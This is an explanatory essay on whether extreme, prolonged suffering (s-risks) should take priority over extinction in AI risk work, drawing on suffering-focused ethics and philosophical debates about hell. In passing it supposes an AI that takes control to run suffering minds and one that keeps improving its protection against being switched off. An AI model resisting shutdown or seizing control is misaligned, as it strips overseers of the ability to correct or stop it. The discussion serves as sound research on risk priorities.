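# Whether extreme and prolonged suffering deserves special weight in AI risk priorities

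## What it means to give extreme suffering special weight

Some people believe that the worst thing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause is vast, intense and lasting suffering, and that preventing this should come before preventing human extinction. Their view rests partly on *suffering-focused ethics*, the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, and partly on a small literature about *s-risks* (suffering risks) that dates from about 2011. Critics rarely deny that such suffering would be dreadful, but they doubt that it should count for so much more than other losses, that it is likely, or that anyone now alive can do much about it.

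In one imagined future, an AI system kills every human, painlessly and without warning, and leaves behind a planet of machines that feel nothing. In another, humanity survives and spreads to other star systems, but most of the beings there, whether human, animal or conscious software, live in inescapable torment. It is easy to say that the second future is worse, but harder to say which is more urgent to prevent, because urgency also depends on how likely each one is and whether anything people do now would change the odds. For the same reasons, a doctor may think rabies is a worse death than heart failure but spend the working day on heart failure.

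### Extreme suffering, existential risks and s-risks

Extreme suffering is suffering so intense that the sufferer would give up almost anything to make it stop. Knutsson and Vinding, two defenders of suffering-focused ethics, give the example of someone whose entire family has just been murdered, and add that far more gruesome cases exist. They put great weight on the victim's own judgment, and hold that outsiders should respect it when victims find their state unbearable and think no good could make up for it. But many victims, such as pigs and people in too much pain to think, can't give such a judgment. Someone else then has to estimate what they would give up, and the estimate becomes less reliable the less the victim's mind resembles a human one.

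An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, gives much the same definition. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten), intensity (how badly each person would fare), and probability. By scope and intensity, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

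Bostrom's scale of intensity stopped at death. Max Daniel, a researcher at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, extended it in a talk the organization published as *S-risks* (2017). Daniel pointed out that being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape is arguably worse than dying in a car crash. An s-risk is at the far end of the scales of both intensity and scope. It is a risk of suffering that would far exceed all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far.

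The two kinds of risk overlap without coinciding:

| | Existential risk | Not an existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| S-risk | AI takes control for good and runs vast numbers of suffering minds | A future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones |
| Not an s-risk | AI kills everyone painlessly | A recession in one country |

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) describes a future with 10^25 miserable beings and ten billion times as many happy ones. Humanity has fulfilled nearly all of its potential in this future, yet the number of miserable beings is about a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) likewise counts mixed futures as s-risks as long as they contain vast amounts of severe suffering.

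*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, draws the boundary differently and treats s-risks as one kind of existential risk. Daniel's talk began from the same idea, but a 2019 addition to the text qualifies it with the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say this universe fulfills humanity's potential, while someone who denies that would call it a catastrophe. So the overlap between s-risks and existential risks depends in part on the moral question of whether happiness can *offset* suffering, meaning make up for it so that the whole is no worse than nothing.

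A second ambiguity causes more problems in practice. "S-risk" can mean a future with more suffering than all of history, or an outcome *worse than extinction*. A large enough future could fit the first meaning through sheer numbers, even if most lives in it went well. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes this point in its 2022 problem profile, *'S-risks'*. It allows that future suffering may well reach that scale, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. A probability for "s-risk" therefore means little unless its author says which meaning it refers to.

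### Three claims that people run together

The claim that extreme suffering deserves special weight can mean at least two things, and people often take it to include a further claim about what AI researchers should do.

*Extra weight* means counting a unit of extreme suffering for more than a unit of happiness or mild suffering, by a finite factor. If the factor is ten, ten units of happiness balance one of extreme suffering. *Lexical priority* is the view that no amount of happiness or lesser harm outweighs any extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionary order, in which later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. *Dominance*, as one might call it, is the practical claim that preventing extreme suffering should come ahead of every other aim of AI safety work, including survival.

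Extra weight and lexical priority are claims about value. Dominance is a claim about how to use scarce money and researchers, and it doesn't follow from either of them. In the 2017 talk, Daniel argued that on nearly any set of values, preventing the worst risks is not always the best thing to do if "worst" refers only to scope and severity. Working on an s-risk would be pointless, however bad it was, if its probability were zero or there were no way to reduce it. Daniel therefore rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks.

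The missing premises concern scale, likelihood and tractability (how much a given effort would change the outcome). Someone who gives extreme suffering extra weight would multiply these factors together. If they count a torment future as a thousand times as bad as extinction but think it ten thousand times less likely, they should still work on preventing extinction, provided the same effort would cut either risk by the same proportion.

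Under lexical priority, no amount of lost happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, but this gives no special place to AI. People are dying in untreated pain today, and others are being tortured. Someone who accepts lexical priority and wants to work on AI has to show that the work would prevent more extreme suffering than, say, getting morphine to hospitals that have none. Showing this again requires premises about scale, likelihood and tractability. For this reason, Knutsson uses "personal disasters" like untreated pain and torture as a reference point, and finds many ways to reduce them that create little risk of anything else.

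In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020), Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, separates three premises: that the long-term future should be the focus (*longtermism*), that reducing severe suffering should have priority there, and that the best way to reduce it is to guard against the worst outcomes. To see what the third premise adds, suppose the future could contain no severe suffering, about as much as today, or an astronomical amount. Someone who cares only about suffering could work to bring today's level down to none or to keep it from becoming astronomical. Choosing the second means believing that an astronomical outcome would add enough suffering to make up for its lower probability. Baumann accepts moderate versions of all three premises, rejects the strong ones, and concludes that s-risk work is valuable "but not orders of magnitude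 more valuable than other work".

A person can also give suffering no special weight and still put s-risks first, if those risks are likely enough, or easy enough to reduce. The Center for Reducing Suffering relies on this point when it argues that making the worst futures less likely is valuable on many moral views, including ones that don't focus particularly on suffering.

Even where dominance is true, it may change less than it seems to, because some AI safety work reduces both kinds of risk, though it is unclear how much. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that getting AI systems to do what humans intend is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. Daniel's toy example shows how much preventing extinction and preventing s-risks can differ: a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years would do little against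 extinction but would end long-lasting torment.

### Where the idea came from

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) asked how space colonisation would affect the total amount of suffering, leaving happiness aside. Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced. Tomasik still advised people who want to reduce suffering to offer support for colonisation in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than try to stop the colonisers, who would probably win anyway.

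Althaus and Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, turned this into a case for a new priority. Preventing extinction, they wrote, is like buying lottery tickets over all possible futures. A few tickets win a utopia, others bring great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth having depends on two numbers. One is the expected ratio of happiness to suffering in the future. The other is what they call the *normative exchange rate*: how much happiness it takes, on a person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Write *H* for expected happiness, *S* for expected suffering and *r* for the exchange rate. Preventing extinction then does good only if

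*H* / *S* > *r*.

If the future holds a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, survival is worthwhile at an exchange rate of ten units of happiness per unit of suffering, but not at a thousand. Under lexical priority, no ratio is high enough if the suffering is extreme. Althaus and Gloor thought that *H* / *S* was probably well above one, giving extreme happiness and extreme suffering equal weight. They also reported that some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) put it at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor considered that far too high for anyone who takes unknown risks seriously.

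The inequality only determines whether preventing extinction is good at all. Althaus and Gloor relied on two further arguments to show that preventing s-risks is better. Almost nobody was working on s-risks, so easy opportunities to reduce them probably remained, and avoiding the very worst futures might be easier than achieving something as specific as a utopia. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement. Althaus and Gloor also limited their conclusion to a suffering-focused perspective, from which s-risks come before extinction risks, and said that people who hold it should cooperate with those working to ensure survival.

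Daniel also claimed that s-risks are not much less probable than extinction caused by AI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's own later guide, DiGiovanni is more cautious, writing that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Part of the difference may be that DiGiovanni refers only to the worst s-risks, and the term "s-risk" is itself ambiguous.

### Who holds it now

80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) placed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", issues the organisation regards as more speculative but possibly critical as AI develops. In 2026 its site still listed them there and still carried the 2022 profile. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks other dangers from AI highest: humans losing control of AI systems,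 and dictators or others using AI to concentrate power.

The Center on Long-Term Risk remains the main group working on s-risks from AI. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its executive director and research director both left during the year, and sets out two main lines of research. One concerns malicious "personas" that language models can pick up in training. The other looks for ways of bargaining that would keep conflicts between powerful AI systems from ending in catastrophe. The group sought $400,000 for 2026. The Center for Reducing Suffering does more on ethics and outreach, and individual donors provide all its money. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff.

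Fewer of these writers defend outright dominance than an outsider might expect. Baumann's endorsement is moderate, and DiGiovanni calls s-risk reduction a candidate for a top priority. Knutsson goes further, holding that people should generally back a measure against extinction only if it leaves the danger of vast, severe suffering no greater than before.

### Why hell is a useful test case

The Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), a podcast episode, introduces s-risks by asking what a risk "hellish in severity" would look like. The comparison is useful because hell is the subject of the oldest detailed discussion of maximal, endless suffering. Theologians and philosophers have long argued over questions that have come up only recently in the s-risk literature: whether anything could justify such suffering, whether the bliss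 of others makes up for it, whether ceasing to exist would be better, and how far a small chance of it should govern a person's life. One large difference is that defenders of hell describe it as a just punishment, while the victims of an s-risk may have done nothing wrong. Daniel also distinguished s-risks from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of hell is reason enough to obey God. The wager, Daniel said, rests on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, whereas worries about s-risks rest on science and general knowledge of the world. This reply addresses the quality of the evidence but leaves open what a person should do if the evidence supports only a very small probability.

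### The questions, in order

Someone who has to judge whether preventing extreme suffering should come first in AI work needs answers to these questions, the moral ones before the empirical ones:

1. Could anyone deserve endless suffering, or is it an evil that nothing a person does could warrant?
2. Is endless suffering infinitely bad, and if so, must even a tiny chance of it override everything else?
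3. How does the badness of suffering grow with its intensity and its duration?
4. How should one add up suffering across many beings: as a plain sum, with extra weight for the extreme cases, or with a threshold that no number of milder harms can cross?
5. Can happiness in some lives make up for extreme suffering in others?
6. Do the answers so far imply that extinction would be better than survival, and does that count against them?
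7. How likely is AI to cause extreme suffering on a vast scale?
8. Given that likelihood, and what people can do about it now, how much should a special weight on suffering change the choice of AI work?

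## Whether endless suffering could be deserved: the debate about hell

If some people deserve to suffer forever, justice requires their suffering, and it might even be wrong to prevent it. Many Christians have believed this about hell. Marilyn McCord Adams, a philosopher of religion, made the best-known case against this view in *Hell and the God of Justice* (1975), and philosophers have argued about it since.

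### The proportionality objection

In *Hell and the Problem of Evil*, Buckareff and Plug describe the traditional hell by five features. Some people stay there forever, they are there because they failed to meet a condition God set for avoiding it, they are badly off at every moment and overall, they cannot leave, and their stay is a punishment. Only retribution, which means giving wrongdoers what they deserve, could justify such a place. Hell cannot reform people who will never get out of it. The suffering itself cannot deter anyone either, because nobody alive can see it, so any deterrence comes from the threat of hell.

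Everything then depends on whether anyone could deserve it:

1. A just punishment does not exceed the gravity of the offence.
2. Every offence that a human being commits has finite gravity.
3. Endless torment is an infinite punishment.
4. So endless torment exceeds the gravity of anything a human being could do, and is unjust.

Defenders of hell rarely dispute the argument's opening principle, that punishment should be proportionate. Anselm, the medieval theologian whose defence of hell is still the starting point for the debate, insisted that God demands satisfaction in proportion to the sin. Effingham (2024), in *Would God Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?*, illustrates the principle by arguing that someone who wrecks a sofa deserves at most a financial penalty, whereas someone who wrecks a house deserves prison. Effingham adds that even Vlad the Impaler must have served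 his time after twenty-six million years.

Most of the dispute is about whether human offences are finite. Stephen Kershnar, whose argument Buckareff and Plug set out, reasons that a person could deserve infinite punishment only by doing infinite harm, either in one act or in endlessly many. A single act could do infinite harm to another human being only by sending that person to hell. But if hell existed to punish that crime, it would be better to have no hell, since then nobody could commit it. A single act might instead harm an infinite being, but the only candidate is God, and classical theology holds that nothing can harm God. Endlessly many harmful acts could be committed only in hell itself, since life on earth is too short and heaven contains no sin.

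Kershnar measures guilt by harm, which is open to question. Someone who shoots at a crowd and misses has hurt nobody but still deserves punishment. Most defenders of hell, however, have not disputed this measure and have instead looked for an infinitely serious offence.

### Offences against an infinite being

Anselm imagined God forbidding someone to look in a certain direction, even though a glance that way seemed likely to save all creation from destruction. He held that looking would be so grave a sin that the sinner could never make amends for it. Thomas Aquinas discussed an argument from rank, that killing a prince is worse than killing a private citizen and God is infinitely greater than any prince. He accepted this argument for sins that turn a person away from the good. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American preacher, started from God's infinite loveliness, according to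 the encyclopedia article *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* sets out the argument in steps. The seriousness of a crime rises with the status of its victim, and God's status is infinite. Every sin is a crime against God, so every sin is infinitely serious and deserves an infinitely serious punishment. Even stealing a neighbour's wallet could count as a crime against God, odd as that looks, because whoever harms a baby also wrongs its mother, and on the theist's view everyone is as precious to God as a baby is to its mother. The claim about status also has some appeal, since killing a person is worse than killing a dog.

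Adams and Jonathan Kvanvig, who wrote *The Problem of Hell* (1993), object that guilt depends on the offender as well as the victim. Courts treat a planned murder as worse than one committed in a fit of passion. Thomas Talbott's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, gives the example of a schizophrenic young man who kills his loving mother because he believes she is an alien who has devoured his real mother. He may need treatment, but he doesn't deserve punishment, however great his mother's worth. If knowledge and intention matter this much, God's greatness alone can't determine how guilty a sinner is.

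Infernalists, who believe that some people will suffer in hell for ever, can reply that worse sinners suffer more harshly there. Talbott compares this to a king who executes all lawbreakers, even jaywalkers, and tries to fit the punishment to the crime by executing jaywalkers more gently. If even the smallest offence takes away all of a person's future happiness, there is little room left to punish worse offences more severely.

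The claim about status also fails in cases that resemble sin against God, where the higher-status victim is harmed through someone else. Killing a saint's best friend seems no worse than killing a criminal's. A defender can answer that saints and criminals are both human, while God is a higher kind of being. But the difference between killing a dog and killing a person shows only that seriousness rises with the kind of victim, not that it rises without limit.

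### Does every sin injure God?

Effingham builds a better version of the argument and finds that it fails at the same point. Its two premises are that every immoral act injures God and that any act that injures God deserves infinite punishment.

Effingham defends the first premise in two ways. First, an all-knowing and perfectly good God witnesses every wrong and feels outrage at it, as bystanders do at a robbery. Offenders are to blame for this outrage even if they don't know anyone is watching, just as a man who urinates on a church wall is to blame for upsetting a busload of nuns he hadn't noticed. Second, God loves the victims, so wrongs against them hurt God too, and courts already consider how a murder affects the people who loved the dead. This defence requires a God who can suffer, which Kershnar's classical theology rules out but many theologians now accept. Its advantage is that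 if even stealing a chocolate bar deserves hell, God need not draw an arbitrary line between those who are just good enough for heaven and those who just miss it.

Effingham bases the second premise on the victim's character instead of the victim's rank. Stealing £100,000 from a hard-working doctor who volunteers at weekends seems to deserve more punishment than stealing it from a crooked politician. God is infinitely good, so an injury to God may seem to deserve infinitely more punishment.

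The mistake is to assume that whatever keeps rising must rise without limit. Someone who cashes cheques for £250, £125, £62.50 and so on for ever gets richer with each one but never has more than £500. Punishment could depend on the victim's virtue in the same way. Suppose the fine for urinating on the church is £25 with nobody watching and £35 in front of the nuns. If *v* stands for the virtue of the witnesses, with the nuns at 1, one formula that fits both cases is

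fine = 25 + 20*v* / (1 + *v*).

The fine rises with the witness's virtue but never exceeds £45. A straight line, 25 + 10*v*, fits the same two cases but has no ceiling. Effingham thinks people's judgments favour the ceiling, because nobody believes that a sufficiently virtuous witness would justify cutting off the man's hand.

An infernalist can say that human judgments are reliable only for human levels of virtue, and that deserved punishment jumps to infinity at God's level. Effingham grants that this is consistent. It answers the charge that a just God and an endless hell contradict each other, but it offers no evidence that punishment rises this way, and the available evidence suggests otherwise. Anyone who says that humans cannot know how punishment depends on God's virtue also has no way to know that hell is just.

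### Those who go on sinning

*Eternally incorrigible* (Himma, 2003) examines the reply that no one's earthly sins deserve an eternity in hell, but the damned keep sinning there, and each sin lengthens the sentence. The arithmetic is sound, since a prisoner who incurs a new day of punishment every day is never released but never serves more time than he deserves. Adams mentioned a gentler version in 1975, in which God punishes an endless series of small offences with an endless series of light penalties.

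Buckareff and Plug call the reply circular, because hell would then exist to punish what people do in hell. They also point out that when God condemns people to an eternity there, they don't yet deserve it. A defender can avoid both objections by making the original sentence finite and extending it only for new offences, as happens when a prisoner attacks a guard. Buckareff and Plug accept that this is possible but note that it abandons the traditional view of hell, because the sentence is no longer permanent from the start.

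Himma concludes that whether the reply succeeds depends on what the suffering in hell is like. This seems right, and the reply works best if the suffering is mild enough that people might choose to keep sinning. If the damned could end extreme suffering by giving up sin, nearly all of them presumably would. If they can't stop sinning, perhaps because the pain has destroyed their ability to think, it's hard to see how they could deserve more pain for it.

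The essay *The Fairness of Hell* defends the related view that keeping someone in hell is like refusing parole to a prisoner who shows no remorse. On this view, the debt remains until the wrongdoer reforms and makes peace with the victim, so it doesn't matter that the original wrong was finite. But a thief who is refused parole normally serves the rest of the sentence and then goes home, remorseful or not, so the comparison doesn't explain why punishment in hell would never end.

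### Hell as a choice

Many recent defenders of hell no longer call it a punishment. If they are right, the objection that hell is a disproportionate punishment fails. C. S. Lewis wrote in the 1940s that its doors are "locked on the inside", and Buckareff and Plug develop this idea into a theory they call *escapism*. In *Divine Love and Hell* (2017), they describe hell as a place that God provides out of love for people who wish to live apart from God. In *Escapism, religious luck, and divine reasons for action* (2009), they say that God gives everyone in hell unlimited chances to leave.

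Matheson objects in a 2014 article that a God who lets people leave hell should also let people leave heaven, which no coherent idea of heaven allows. Talbott argues that anyone who chooses misery while knowing what life with God and life without God are like is too irrational for the choice to count as free. He thinks people who don't know this are rejecting a caricature, and God can go on correcting their mistakes. Jerry Walls, another philosopher of religion, answers that people can deceive themselves forever and that God couldn't undeceive them without taking away their freedom. Talbott thinks a loving God would sometimes interfere anyway, as a father would physically stop his daughter from killing herself.

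Rooney (2024), in *Hell? Yes!*, rejects Talbott's demand for full information. Someone who chooses water has thereby not chosen milk, even if they never thought of milk. Similarly, Rooney argues, someone who prefers a serious wrong to the good has turned away from God, even if they never thought about God. Ignorance of the consequences is often part of the fault. A man who commits a sexual assault rarely grasps what it will do to the victim, and much of his guilt lies in not caring to find out. Rooney calls such reasons "Moorean", after the philosopher G. E. Moore, because a Christian may be surer that people can sin through their own fault than of any premise in an argument that implies they can't.

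Rooney is convincing about responsibility, but being responsible for a wrong doesn't mean consenting to everything that follows from it. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash without having agreed to be trapped in the burning car. Rooney can connect the fault with an endless outcome only if people persist in sin for ever, so the defence faces some of the same difficulties as the continuing-sin reply. It also assumes the classical Christian account of sin, so it gives anyone who doesn't hold that account no reason to believe in a just hell.

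Escapism is also a defense of something much milder than torment. Buckareff and Plug allow that people in hell may have lives that are good for them overall, though far worse than life in heaven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar "mild" view, on which the damned don't suffer badly enough to want to leave, all things considered. A hell like this contains no extreme suffering in the sense that matters for this report.

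Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, leaves the proportionality objection open and argues that answering it wouldn't be enough. A good justifies allowing some suffering only if it is worth at least as much as the suffering is bad, and if preventing the suffering would mean losing the good or allowing something at least as bad. Harris imagines Michael shooting his friend Max in the leg to stop him walking into traffic. Max's life is worth more than an uninjured leg, but Michael had no good reason to shoot because a shout would have worked.

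Harris argues that justice fails the second test. Christians believe that God saves people who don't deserve it and remains just, so God could save everyone and still be just. Freedom fails too if, as Augustine taught, God can call people in a way that ensures they freely accept. Harris ends up with "skeptical infernalism", the position that God may have a reason for hell that humans can't discover. Like Effingham's rising curve, this protects belief in hell from contradiction without providing evidence for it. The objection to endless torment as a punishment therefore remains strong, and the best replies to it make hell milder or possible to leave.

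### What carries over to AI

The replies that defend punishment all assume an offender, so they don't apply to pigs in an automated farm, which have committed no offence, or to a conscious program created already in pain, which hasn't had time to commit one. These victims didn't choose their fate either.

A victim who has committed no offence does not deserve even an hour of torture, so the argument no longer depends on the disputed premises that human guilt is finite and that an AI could make suffering last for ever. Inflicting such suffering violates the principle of proportionate punishment more clearly than hell does.

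The principle would be harder to apply if someone used AI to punish real wrongdoers. Kershnar's argument relies on the claim that no human act can do unlimited harm to other people, but someone who deliberately set up torment for billions of minds could come closer to doing so than any criminal in history. A strict retributivist might think this person deserved to suffer on the same scale. Harris's point about mercy applies even then, because no one is obliged to carry out a punishment, or to allow it, just because someone deserves it.

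None of this gives preventing torment priority over preventing extinction. A child whom an AI kills painlessly along with everyone else has done nothing to deserve that either. Suppose the injustice of a harm is the amount by which it exceeds what the victim deserves. An innocent victim deserves no harm, so the injustice is the whole harm. Torment is then a greater injustice than painless death only if it is a greater harm, which is the point in dispute. The same is true for a guilty victim, because the amount of harm they deserve is subtracted equally from both.

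The way people rank legal punishments is weak evidence about whether death is worse than prolonged torment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually regard execution as a more serious penalty than life in prison without parole, but life in an ordinary prison is not prolonged torture.

### Two kinds of proportion

The claim that preventing torment should come first requires a different principle, that the worse a harm is, the more effort its prevention deserves, other things being equal. This might be called *proportionate concern*. Proportionate punishment limits what others may do to someone in return for past conduct, whereas proportionate concern is a way to compare possible future harms, whoever suffers them and whether or not anyone is to blame. An AI catastrophe could be an accident. The limit on punishment would then not apply, because nobody would be punishing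 anyone, but there would still be a harm to prevent.

Even if nobody could deserve endless suffering, it doesn't follow that such suffering is the worst of all evils or that preventing it must come first, though the inference is easy to make. A newborn baby doesn't deserve a pinprick, but preventing pinpricks isn't urgent. Guilt needn't lower someone's priority either. A doctor will treat a man bleeding heavily after a fight he started before an innocent bystander with a sprained ankle, because the doctor goes by how badly each patient is hurt, even if the man's guilt may matter in court.

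The two principles also have different implications for people who build AI. A developer can obey a ban on inflicting torment by not building systems that torture anyone, which takes no money away from preventing extinction. Someone can therefore accept the ban without exception and still spend a whole career on preventing extinction. Proportionate concern, by contrast, is a principle for dividing limited money and attention.

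The debate about hell does offer some evidence about how bad suffering can be. Many people feel that even a mass murderer should not suffer for ever. If they're right, suffering eventually becomes bad enough to outweigh the demand for retribution. Effingham's remark about Vlad the Impaler also suggests that length matters, since a year of torment might be fair where twenty-six million years would not be. But these judgments are about suffering and retribution, so they don't show how suffering compares with the loss of billions of lives, or of the happiness those lives would have contained.

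Harris's two tests apply more directly to a company that defends a risk of vast suffering by pointing to the benefits of its AI. The company has to show that the benefits are large enough and that there is no safer way to get them. If waiting five years would bring the same benefits with less risk of torment, their size alone doesn't justify going ahead now.

### Consent and the ability to leave

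The reply that people in hell choose to be there is more useful for designing AI systems than for comparing torment with extinction. It implies that a bad situation wrongs a person less, or perhaps not at all, when that person understands it, can think clearly and is free to leave for something better. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone in hell could meet these conditions, but it is reasonable to require them in any system that might contain conscious minds.

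Adams argued that people can't adequately imagine suffering beyond anything they are able to experience, and that they are less responsible for a choice to the extent that they can't help failing to imagine its results. Adams was writing about sinners who risk hell, but the argument applies just as well to someone who signs a contract to have their mind copied into a computer. If the copy's life went terribly wrong, the signature would not make its torment acceptable. The copy knows what its life is like and can judge it better than the person who signed, so the copy's freedom to leave matters more than the signer's agreement at the start.

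A working exit would also rule out most prolonged extreme suffering. Anyone who would give up almost anything to make the suffering stop will leave if leaving is possible and requires giving up less than that. Exceptions include a mother who endures torture to protect her child. Otherwise, extreme suffering lasts only when the victim has no exit or is prevented from using one. Max Daniel's imagined shutdown after a thousand years would limit the torment, but someone could suffer for 999 years before it came, whereas an exit would let the victim decide when to stop.

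Many victims couldn't use an exit. A pig wouldn't understand it, and a person in enough pain might not be able to act. A designer could also build a mind that suffers but has no wish to leave. Such a mind would be somewhat like the damned in R. Zachary Manis's account of hell, who are so spiteful that they want to stay in torment to prove God wrong. Minds like these need an outside limit on how much they can suffer, or someone with the power to stop the system.

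If a program can escape only by having its operator delete it, it must choose between suffering and ceasing to exist. That is better than no choice, but much worse than being free to leave hell for heaven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the idea that God might refuse to let the damned cease to exist because he hopes they will repent, as a friend would stop a young person with temporary depression from committing suicide. An operator might likewise delay a deletion, but only while there was a realistic prospect of repairing whatever caused the pain, and the operator would have to relieve the suffering in the meantime.

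## Whether endless suffering is infinitely bad, and what follows from tiny chances of it

*Divine Evil* (2007), which Philip Kitcher wrote up from the philosopher David Lewis's outline after Lewis died, argues that hell would be infinitely worse than all the suffering and sin in the history of life, because it is more intense than any earthly suffering and never ends. Lewis thought that people who argue about God and evil usually argue about the wrong evils. They ask why a good God would allow wars and diseases, although Christians believe that God himself does something far worse. He called the usual debate "something of a sideshow" in a letter of July 2000, which Stephanie Lewis printed in her chapter of Loewer and Schaffer's *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015).

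The claim that s-risks dwarf all other risks has the same form. It starts from an outcome that would exceed all past suffering in intensity and scale, assumes that badness grows with both, and concludes that other dangers hardly matter by comparison. But Lewis was addressing people who already believed in hell, so he didn't have to ask how likely it was. Anyone using the argument to choose between risks does have to consider that. Lewis was also judging God's character more than the state of the world. He held that a God who was merely disposed to inflict eternal torment would be horrendously evil, even if everyone submitted to him and hell stayed empty. An empty hell contains no suffering, so this part of the argument gives no reason to rank one future below another.

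### Lamont's reply

The best-developed answer to Lewis comes from John Lamont, a follower of Thomas Aquinas, in *The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011). Lamont separates the complaint that hell is an unjust punishment for finite wrongs from the complaint that God would be a monster even if the punishment were just, because he created beings who could end up there. Lamont replies that hell is just because the damned freely go on choosing evil for ever. He adds that their punishment is bad for them but good absolutely speaking because it reflects the justice of creation, as Gasparov summarises the point in *Would Existence of Hell Be an Evil?* (2021).

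Much of this depends on theology. To explain why the damned never repent, Lamont argues that people ultimately act on a choice of what kind of life to live, and that every motive independent of this choice has a physical basis. A soul without a body would then presumably have nothing to draw it away from the life it had chosen. Gasparov adds that heaven and hell are by definition final states, with no second chance. Neither point applies to a mind running on a computer, which has a physical basis throughout and could change whenever the hardware or software did. The claim that the punishment is good absolutely speaking relies on Aquinas's teleological view that goodness and evil depend on the purposes of things. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to think suffering that helps nobody is good. Even if the view is accepted, the argument covers only victims who are guilty.

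Lamont's distinction between injustice and badness is useful without the theology, because risks are ranked by how bad they are. He concedes much to Lewis about badness, since he never denies that hell is dreadful for the people in it. Gasparov suspects that Lewis was relying on something like a utilitarian count of pleasure and pain, which a Christian is free to reject. People comparing s-risks with other dangers need a count of this kind, so it matters to them whether endless suffering would make the total infinite.

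### Endless does not mean infinitely bad

Suppose someone suffers for ever, but each year is half as bad as the one before. If the first year has a badness of 1, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

If each year of endless suffering is half as bad as the year before, all of it together is only twice as bad as the first year, and the first ten years account for 99.9% of the total badness.

Suffering that fades can still add up to an infinite total. If the second year is half as bad as the first, the third a third as bad, the fourth a quarter as bad and so on, the sum grows without limit, though very slowly. It reaches about 14 after a million years and 100 only after some 10^43 years. So whether endless suffering is infinitely bad depends on how fast the badness of later years shrinks, either because the victim feels less or because later suffering adds less to the badness of the whole.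 How felt badness actually changes over time is a separate question. The suffering in the hell Lewis had in mind doesn't fade at all, and a constant amount every year adds up to infinity.

### How long an AI could make suffering last

The traditional hell is necessarily permanent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so its chance of ending in any given year is zero. Any machine has some chance of stopping, because parts wear out, power supplies fail, and rivals or repentant owners may switch it off. If a system that torments people has the same chance *h* of ending each year, the chance that it is still running after *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and its expected duration is 1/*h* years.

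For *h* = 10^-6, the expected duration is a million years. The torment has an even chance of ending within about 693,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting more than ten million. This would be an unprecedented horror, but as long as *h* stays constant and above zero, the chance that it lasts forever is zero.

The yearly chance that the torment ends may not stay constant, since an AI that kept getting better at protecting itself might make its own end less likely each year. If that chance fell from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the torment would have an even chance of never ending. If it fell more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the torment would be certain to end, but its *expected* duration would be infinite. This is because the chance that it is still going after *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), and these chances add up without limit, like the slowly fading suffering above.

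Not knowing *h* can be enough to make the expected duration infinite. Someone who treats every value of *h* between 0 and 1 as equally likely should also put the chance of survival past year *n* at 1/(*n* + 1). A physical limit on duration makes the expected duration finite, but its value still depends heavily on the starting assumption. If nothing can last longer than 10^100 years, the expected duration is about 231 years for this person, but more than 10^97 years for someone who treats every power of ten from 10^-100 up to 1 as equally likely for *h*. Nobody has evidence that would settle which assumption is right, so an argument that multiplies by such an uncertain expected duration deserves little trust.

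Physics probably limits how long torment by AI could last, because computers need energy and the universe is running out of usable energy. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) mentions two proposals for getting around this limit. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a finite store of energy could power infinite computation if the computer hibernated between bursts of activity and the universe had a particular structure. Frank Tipler proposed a method for a universe with a different structure. Anders Sandberg has since argued that neither is likely to work, because our universe appears to have neither structure. Torment by AI would therefore almost certainly end. But Wilkinson points out that Dyson's universe is still possible for all anyone knows, and any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite amount, is infinite.

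### Sampson's dilemma

The possibility of a literal hell is a problem for people who rank dangers by *expected value*, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, the Purdue University philosopher Eric Sampson addresses secular longtermists who reason this way. They already spend money on preventing disasters that probably won't happen, because so much would be lost if they happened. To these disasters Sampson adds what he calls *religious catastrophe*, in which trillions of people or more spend eternity in hell, or something like it, for rejecting the one true God or religion.

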